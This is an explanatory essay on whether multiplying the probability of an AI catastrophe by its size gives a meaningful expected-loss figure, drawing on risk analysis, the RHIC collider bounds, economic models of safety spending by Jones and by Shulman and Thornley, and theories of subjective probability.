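# Expected-loss figures for AI catastrophe: does multiplying probability by magnitude mean anything?

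## What does it mean to multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by its size?

An expected-loss figure for AI catastrophe is the estimated chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a disaster, multiplied by the estimated harm the disaster would do. In the simplest case, if there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. Economists, philosophers and policy writers use such figures to argue for spending on safety or for restraint in building AI.

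The figure of 80 million deaths is an average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people and a 99% chance that it kills no one. Neither outcome has 80 million deaths. If a thousand planets like this one each ran the same risk, about ten would lose everyone, and deaths would average 80 million per planet. Much of the dispute over these figures concerns what people who have only one planet can learn from such an average.

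### The formula

Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For a single kind of event, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it like this:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

L is the loss, in whatever unit the analyst picks, such as deaths or dollars. P(E) is the probability of the event E, say an AI catastrophe before 2100. An E followed by square brackets means "the average of", so E[L] is the average loss over everything that might happen. The upright bar means "given that", so E[L | E] is the average loss in the cases where the event occurs. The formula requires a loss that is never negative and is zero when the event does not happen. The average loss must also be finite, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

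The second factor is an average because "a catastrophe" covers many outcomes. As an invented example, let E be any AI disaster that kills at least a billion people, with a probability of 1%. Suppose that nine in ten such disasters would kill 1 billion people and the tenth would kill all 8 billion. Then E[L | E] is 0.9 × 1 billion + 0.1 × 8 billion, or 1.7 billion deaths, and the expected loss is 1% of that, or 17 million deaths. Multiplying the same 1% by 8 billion would give 80 million, almost five times too much, because it pairs the probability of a broad class of disasters with the loss from the worst of them. The mistake can't arise in the opening example because its event, the death of everyone, has only one possible size.

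The formula holds whatever numbers people put into it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it separates likelihood from severity but supplies no value for either, and no agreed value for humanity's future. Everyone in this debate therefore accepts the multiplication, but they dispute the inputs and whether the output is the right thing to look at.

### Where the product comes from, and an early objection

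The practice of multiplying a loss by its probability began with gambling. Abraham de Moivre measured a player's risk as the sum staked times the probability of losing it, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, dates the pairing of probability with consequence to de Moivre's work of 1711. Insurers priced policies on the same principle, and engineers adopted it in the twentieth century. Dutch planners used it in 1953 for the Delta Works flood defences, according to EncycloReader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) credits a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety with bringing this sense of "risk" into risk analysis.

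In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called the definition of risk as probability times consequence misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever their products are the same. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. The 1% chance of extinction in the opening example has an expected loss of 80 million deaths, and so does a hazard that is certain to kill 800,000 people a year for a century. But the 1% gamble kills either everyone or no one, while the yearly hazard leaves billions of people alive, with a hundred years to find a remedy.

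Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters can reply that the two risks deserve equal effort. If they instead think extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, they can add the generations that would never live to the loss L, which makes the two products unequal. Both replies rest on a moral judgment about what to count, which arithmetic can't settle.

Kaplan and Garrick themselves proposed keeping the components separate. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% that would cause $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and harm to reputation.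 The method doesn't require the analyst to convert these consequences to a single unit.

Here is such a list for AI. It uses the invented numbers from above and adds a smaller kind of disaster.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but contained disaster | 4% | 1 million | 5% | 40,000 |
| Global catastrophe with survivors | 0.9% | 1 billion | 1% | 9 million |
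| Human extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 0.1% | 8 million |

The fourth column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotted against deaths, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, and they held that the risk is the curve, not its average. The table gives an average of 17.04 million deaths, but a reader with only that figure could not reconstruct the table. They could not tell, for instance, that extinction contributes nearly half the average but only one-fiftieth of the chance that any disaster happens, or that the most likely kind of disaster contributes almost nothing to the average. A reader who has the table and doubts the extinction row can remove it and see what remains.

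Critics of the reactor study had already noticed that a list of scenarios leaves out whatever the analyst failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the same is true of every alternative, including the decision not to build, and they added a row for "other" scenarios. The evidence for filling in that row is that no such scenario has happened yet. This is decent evidence for a type of turbine that has operated for many years, but much weaker evidence for AI systems, which change from year to year.

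They acknowledged that one can reduce a risk curve to a single number, for example by calculating expected utility (the same weighted average, but of how good or bad outcomes are rather than of deaths or money), but warned that this loses a great deal of information. Risk analysts have only partly followed them. An engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, gives the expected-damage formula but calls the list of scenarios the more general definition, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the full spread of outcomes. But a single number is easier to put in a budget, and Aven (2012), in *The risk concept*, found that expected values still strongly influenced the field despite the arguments against them.

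### Existential catastrophe, p(doom) and subjective probability

Many of the AI figures concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three endpoints that can overlap: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which recovery is impossible, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over civilization's direction and any means of regaining it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for less severe disasters, which affect about a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery.

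An existential catastrophe could in principle involve no deaths, because disempowered people might be numerous, healthy and rich. Anyone who multiplies the probability of existential catastrophe by 8 billion deaths implicitly assumes that every such catastrophe is an extinction.

The probability in these calculations is often someone's "p(doom)", an informal term for their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie note that many experts give a p(doom) without a date, and that "doom" can mean extinction to one expert and disempowerment to another. The missing date is as serious as the missing definition, because a constant 1% chance per year compounds to about 63% over a century. A figure of "1%" with no time period could therefore describe a remote danger or a likely one.

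A p(doom) is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence. A frequency, by contrast, comes from counting how often something happens in repeated trials. Kaplan and Garrick explain how a number can express a belief about something that happens only once. In their example, you draw a coupon at random from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that the coupon is numbered 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for a horse race. A person who gives AI extinction a probability of 1% is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 10 or lower.

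The basket explains what the number means as a report of someone's confidence, but risk analysts disagree about whether that confidence has any basis. Kaplan and Garrick thought that a shortage of data was no reason to avoid probability, because with too little data there is nothing else to use. Kaplan went further and argued that evidence, properly processed, determines the probability, leaving no role for opinion or personality. Lohn thinks probability suits this subject badly. It handles the randomness of rolling a die well, but AI is more like rolling a die without knowing what is written on some of its faces. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in the thing itself. Lohn also cites a 250-fold gap between the estimates of a sceptical and a concerned group, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view unless the two groups had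 very different evidence.

### Four tests of a meaningful figure

People can use quite different tests to judge whether an expected-loss figure is meaningful. Four of these tests recur in the questions that follow.

The easiest test to pass is internal consistency. The probabilities can't contradict each other, and both factors have to refer to the same event over the same period. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and existential catastrophe a 3% chance fails, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. So does someone who multiplies a p(doom) that includes disempowerment by 8 billion deaths. But consistency rules out very little, since a probability of 0.001% and one of 90% can each be part of a consistent set of beliefs.

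A figure might also be meaningful in the sense that it matches the world and evidence could show it to be wrong. We can test a weather forecaster this way by checking whether rain falls on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance. We have no comparable series of cases for AI catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to check the estimate. Parts of the estimate may be easier to check. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond, though they add that results from present systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

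An expected loss on its own is of little help to someone who has to choose. Kaplan and Garrick point out that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept risks for the benefits that come with them and need to compare options. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents 8 million expected deaths. If it is 0.01%, the safeguard prevents 80,000. A government that would pay for the safeguard to prevent 80,000 deaths can go ahead without finding out which probability is right. Multiplying doesn't help a government that would pay only to prevent a million, because it still has to find out which probability is right, and experts disagree about that.

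Finally, a figure might be well enough supported to justify imposing a decision on people who disagree with it. A donor can give money away on a hunch, but a regulator who halts a company's work burdens people whose own probabilities may be far lower, and owes them a better reason, though it is not obvious how much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the evidence that science requires before it accepts a claim from the evidence that can reasonably guide policy, which may be weaker. For example, an airline should delay a flight over a suspected engine defect even if the engine may turn out to be sound. Few passengers would object, because the delay is minor and they are the ones in danger. Restrictions on AI are a heavier burden, and the people who bear it may not believe in the danger.

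A figure can pass one of these tests and fail another. This happens even with weather forecasts, which can be checked. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished among a forecast's agreement with the forecaster's own judgment, its agreement with the weather, and its benefit to the people who use it. Murphy reported that benefit does not always rise in step with accuracy. For AI, the results of these tests can differ much more. A careful person's p(doom) may be consistent and sincere even though nobody can check it. A rough estimate may be good enough for a donor choosing between two research groups but far too weak to justify a law. A well-founded estimate would not help anyone choose what to do if no action could change the risk.

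## Which expected-loss calculations have been made, and what did they conclude?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also used evidence from nature to put limits on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, so if such collisions were dangerous, we should see the damage. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that RHIC had less than 2 chances in 100 million of destroying the Earth during its ten-year run. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper limits ranging from 2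 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

- Dar and colleagues' main limit: 0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 deaths
- Busza and colleagues' most cautious limit: 0.00001 × 6 billion = 60,000 deaths

Dar and colleagues had called a chance of 2 in 100 million a safe limit, and it sounds negligible, but the same risk does not sound safe when expressed as 120 expected deaths.

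### Why 120 deaths is a ceiling

Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on the expected loss, not a prediction, because he calculated it from the physicists' upper limit on the risk. Suppose you draw a hundred tickets from a huge drum and none of them wins. Winning tickets probably make up no more than a few per cent of the drum, but there may be none. The Moon's survival likewise rules out a high chance of disaster, but the true chance could be anywhere below the physicists' limit, and it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

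The ceiling is also softer than it looks. In a note added in 2015, Kent worked out that if the risk were as high as Busza and colleagues' limits allow, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of lasting until now. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. (The same note corrects the largest limit, which Kent's journal version had doubled by mistake.)

An estimate can have much weaker support than a bound. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in 1959 that the wartime atomic bomb project would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, had exceeded 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would yield such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

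To use a bound without mistaking it for an estimate, Kent proposed asking whether you would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. If you wouldn't, the bound alone should not reassure you, though it might together with other arguments. Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. Since people are generally averse to risk, Kent argued, a gamble with an average of 120 deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to equating rare disasters with frequent nuisances doesn't undermine this argument, which uses probability times deaths only as a minimum for how bad the gamble is.

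Álvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication does show how much danger a small-looking bound leaves open, although it would be absurd to treat the answer as a forecast. The physicists had misjudged how much danger their bounds left open. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, one destruction of the Earth would be expected in that time. Busza and colleagues at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed such remarks, tightened their limits tenfold and rested their case on the theoretical arguments.

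Kent derived a tolerable risk from an existing rule for nuclear waste sites. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million a year. Kent assumed such an accident would kill about five people, so the rule allows roughly 5 × 0.000001, or 0.000005, expected deaths a year. Dividing that figure by 6 billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, as the tolerable annual chance of killing everyone. Dar and colleagues' bound, spread over ten years, is two million times higher.

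This answer depends on the comparison chosen. Some officials preferred to compare RHIC's risk with the risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity, which is around 10⁻⁹ a year. The same bound fails that test by a factor of only about two. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, and showed that counting future generations would tighten the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent conceded that these limits could be too strict, because they leave out the experiment's benefits to society.

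Nobody can repeat even the first step for AI, because there is no natural record spanning billions of years, like the Moon's survival, that could put an upper limit on the risk. Expected-loss calculations for AI start instead from someone's judgment of the probability.

### From a price per life to a government budget

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner seems to have been the first to apply cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies Posner's method to AI, valuing each life at $50,000, and also uses a second method, which counts all the world's wealth as lost. From these, it estimates the cost of extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion.

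Posner's price of $50,000 per life is very low. American agencies use about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Replacing Posner's price with this one makes each life count for 200 times as much, without any new information about the danger.

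Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the official prices to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing disasters even if it cares only about people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For its probability they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they find the chance that at least one happens by subtracting the chance that none does:

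1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% a century is about 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of 9 billion people gives each person at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so each person's chance of dying in one within a decade is at least 1.03%. After a small deduction for people who will die of something else first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

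Each step adds an assumption. Ord's 10% is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, which need not kill anyone, but Shulman and Thornley treat it as the probability of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They also acknowledge reasons to think that the danger is lower this decade than later. Ord's AI figure affects the total most, since by the same method AI alone accounts for about 1.05 of the 1.85 percentage points.

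They then cost a ten-year programme that includes vaccines, disease surveillance, arms control and AI safety research, at under $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
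2. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits of $646 billion against costs of $400 billion. With inputs they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

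These three steps don't use the figures of 17%, 1.85% and 1%. Those figures make it believable that there is at least 0.1 percentage points of risk to remove, but the benefit depends only on the 0.1. If the programme cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points, it would fail the test, whether the original risk was 1.85% or 10%. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about our own, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the claim is a judgment, and they acknowledge that they have not fully defended it.

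The total is also not very informative about AI. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion, about 3%, would go to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest to biological threats. The biological spending can be justified without any estimate of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures cost. There is no comparable historical record for estimating the benefit of the $10 billion for AI.

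### What share of national income?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones took on AI alone, and asked what share of its income a society should spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

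u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no extinction, and β shrinks V a little because it lies in the future. At the best choice of x, the last dollar spent on safety costs exactly as much satisfaction as it brings. Its cost is u′(c), the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. Its benefit is the fall in risk that it buys, −δ′(x), times the value of the life at stake:

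u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiply both sides by x and divide both by c × u′(c). The left side becomes x/c, the ratio of safety spending to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this ratio is s/(1 − s). Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) then splits it into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x)x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)]

In words, the ratio equals effectiveness × risk × value of life. Jones first fills in the factors with rough numbers.

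- **Effectiveness, 0.01.** If everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of its current level. At that rate, doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk to about 0.993%. Jones calls this plausible and cites no measurement.
- **Risk, 1%.** This is Jones's benchmark for the next two decades. It is below the medians of 5% and 10% that AI researchers gave in the survey Jones cites.
- **Value of life, 180.** The official $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023.

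The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) on reducing the risk.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. Some of the risk stays whatever anyone spends, and the rest shrinks by a constant proportion with each further dollar. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The danger comes after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changed the inputs one at a time:

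| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
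| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Halving either the risk or the value of a life gives the same 8.3%, because the result depends only on their product. A society may also need to spend less if its spending is more effective.

Effectiveness accounts for the increase from 1.8% to 15.8%. At the baseline solution, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275% of its level, over 27 times the rough figure. The other two factors are smaller than in the rough calculation.

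Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk, for instance, could be anything from 0% to 2%, and the removable share anything from none to all. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. From the baseline, lowering the risk to 0.1% is enough to make zero spending best, and so is making either the removable share or the effect of spending a fifth as large. The average also depends on the ranges Jones chose, and rises to 20.7% if the risk can be as high as 10%. In every run the imaginary society knows its own inputs, and a society that did not know them might do best with an amount other than the 8.1% average.

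The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, wrongly gives "above 8 per cent" as the result of Jones's baseline case. That case gives 15.8%. The 8% figure is an average across simulations, and in a third of them the optimal spending is zero.

### Do Jones's figures add up?

Jones's recommended spending is hard to reconcile with the model's value of a life. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline case is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

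If we count all ten years of spending and keep Jones's other baseline inputs, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The risk would have to exceed about 2.4% to justify any spending. A risk of 5%, the lower of the survey medians, would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. The same correction applies to the rough calculation. Its 1.8% is a share of a single year's income, which is about 0.18% a year when spread over ten years.

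Jones has kept to the original figures. Gilson (2026) reported in January that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Jones would not name an exact amount but was confident that it was far above current spending. That may well be true even after the correction, because current spending is tiny and the first projects may be much better value than the model assumes. The argument would then depend on how good those projects are, which cannot be determined from the model.

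Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questioned a different input, the price of a life. She inferred a price from US spending on asteroid defence, which she put at a generous $3 billion. She guessed that this spending had halved the danger, which would lower the chance of losing the whole US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points and prevent about 4,000 expected deaths. On these figures, the government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now. With Chevalier's price, the recommended spending would be zero even in Jones's uncorrected baseline.

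Chevalier's calculation measures what a government has paid, which may be less than it should pay. She accepts that society should invest significantly in protecting against AI risk, and she suggests that voters may find small probabilities hard to judge. She also points out that protection against extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it.

### How far does the money lower the risk?

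The case for spending money on a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it. The size of the risk only limits how large that reduction can be. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of happening and nothing can change that, while another has a 0.2% chance that a billion dollars would halve. The billion should go to the second danger, even though the first is fifty times as likely.

How much spending would reduce the risk is the input with the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley assume at least 0.1, over twenty times as much. Their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which may be cheaper to prevent, but neither calculation includes a measurement that could be used to determine which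 figure is more accurate for AI.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides, Lashkari put two question marks over Jones's effectiveness figure of 0.01. Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. A reader commenting on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom" is a factor of ten) asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might backfire. Jones's model excludes that possibility because the risk in it can only fall as spending rises, yet people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

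The same project can also achieve more or less depending on what else is in place. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered disease that has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better surveillance would halve the second, so either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only 0.25 points. We therefore can't work out what a hundred billion dollars would achieve by multiplying an estimate for the first billion by a hundred.

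The level of risk matters directly when deciding whether to build a dangerous technology at all, because not building it removes the whole risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a planner who makes this choice for all of humanity. They find that even a low chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. If the risk can't be brought to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. The planner would accept the remaining risk only if greater wealth could raise human welfare without limit.

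No such planner exists, and a company that stops on its own may be overtaken by a rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though each expects to end up worse off. Rules that change those incentives, such as limits on resources or binding commitments, can improve outcomes in some circumstances. The size of a safety budget may therefore be a poor guide to how far the risk will fall.

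*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) estimates both what one safety measure would take from customers and how much it would reduce risk. It models a laboratory that divides its computing power among building stronger systems, safety research and serving customers. The laboratory moves some computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The reduction is 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, so the measure's value still depends on the starting risk. But Gan's main question is whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from the work on stronger systems, and the answer is the same at both levels of risk. People who disagree about the danger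 could therefore agree on that choice if they accept Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so this calculation also assumes the effect of safety research.

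## What does a probability mean for an event that has never happened, and could it be shown wrong?

Shulman and Thornley took their 10% chance of an AI catastrophe from Ord, and Jones used 1%. Neither figure came from counting past AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Philosophers disagree about what such a number refers to, and therefore about whether anything could show it is wrong.

### Counting cases and pricing bets

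To a frequentist, a probability is a proportion. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt went through parish death records and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. The example comes from the Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* (2026), which contrasts Graunt's figure with p(doom).

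Frequentists have trouble with events that happen only once. If you toss a fair coin a single time, the proportion of heads is either 0 or 1, and a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how some frequentists responded by defining probability as the proportion that would emerge if the trials went on forever. Shulman and Thornley similarly ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence. People have tossed enough coins to guess how a longer run would go, but nobody has observed how even one of these worlds turns out. The encyclopedia entry questions whether there is any fact about what such imagined proportions would be.

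In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which de Finetti defined by a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If 30 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell the ticket, your probability of rain is 30%. This definition needs no past cases, so it applies to single events as well as repeated ones.

Treating probabilities as fair betting prices requires those prices to be consistent with each other. Suppose Ann gives one horse a 40% chance of winning a race and another horse 30%, but gives only a 60% chance that one of the two will win. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $100 if the first horse wins, for $40, and a similar ticket on the second horse, for $30. He then buys from her, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if either horse wins. Ann has paid $70 and received $60. If either horse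 wins, she collects $100 and owes $100, and if neither wins, she collects and owes nothing. She loses $10 whatever happens, even though she considered all three prices fair.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however events turn out. A person can be led to accept one if and only if their beliefs break the rules of probability. People have a reason to keep their probabilities consistent even about events they will never bet on because, as Ramsey observed, an inconsistent person's choices would depend on the wording of the options.

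Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, also showed how to find a person's probabilities without using money. Suppose you value a beach holiday at 100, a city break at 70 and a wet week by the sea at 0. If you can't choose between the city break and a trip to the beach that rain would ruin, your probability of dry weather must be 70%. In general, if you are indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it doesn't, then

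P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)]

where u is how much you value each outcome. Savage proved in 1954 that if all of a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. On this theory, a minister who refuses to state a probability of AI catastrophe still reveals one by deciding how much to give up to prevent it.

Followers of de Finetti add one rule, which covers learning. When you become certain of some evidence E, your new probability for X must equal the probability you previously gave X assuming E was true. Beyond that, they allow almost any belief. In the encyclopedia entry's example, you could be certain that a sentence in the entry rules the universe and still meet every requirement. Consistency protects you from a guaranteed loss, but it doesn't bring your beliefs closer to the truth.

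De Finetti's definition runs into a practical problem with extinction. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him £1 million if the world ended. He should have paid nothing for it, however likely he thought that was, because he could never have collected. For the same reason, the market price of such bets would be close to zero even if every trader expected extinction.

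The terms of a loan could partly reveal how likely a borrower thinks extinction is. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a 20% chance could take $100 now and promise to repay $125 in 2050 if the world is still here. Ignoring interest, they would consider this fair, because 80% of $125 is $100. But the terms they accept would also reflect how much they prefer to have money sooner, and having to repay the loan would not show that 20% had been too high.

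### Uncertainty with no number attached

Some economists deny that every uncertain event has a probability in any useful sense. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. On his account, we can work out a probability from symmetry, as with rolling a six on a die, or from records of similar cases, as an insurer does for the chance that a building burns. Neither method works for a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, because the situation is too unlike any other. The manufacturer can only make an estimate, for which there is, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

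Knight conceded that the difference is one of degree, though people often cite him as having drawn a sharp line. His reason was that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always find some loosely similar cases. He also insisted that business people do form probabilities in these situations. They make an estimate and judge how far to trust it, and what they do depends as much on that judgment as on the estimate.

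Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave as examples of uncertain matters the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that because people have to act anyway, they behave as if they had multiplied each possible gain and loss by its probability and only had to add up the results. He was describing the economics of his day, but the description also fits an expected-loss figure for AI.

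Savage's theorem is the standard reply. Pawitan and Lee (2021) write in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the theorem's axioms must treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability, so the chance of a politician's re-election is the same kind of thing as the chance that a coin lands heads. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* gives the corresponding argument from betting. If we can find the odds at which a person would bet for or against any event, Knight's categories of risk and uncertainty become indistinguishable.

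The reply depends on the axioms, and Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices in which many reasonable people break them. In a version from the economics teaching site EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if the ball drawn matches your bet. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

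Each preference seems sensible because it picks the bet whose chances are known, which are 30 in 90 for the first and 60 in 90 for the second. But no probability for black can explain both. Preferring red to black means thinking that black has less than a one-in-three chance, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means thinking that black is more likely than red and so has more than a one-in-three chance. Ellsberg concluded that we can't infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, although the people who make them choose in a deliberate and orderly way.

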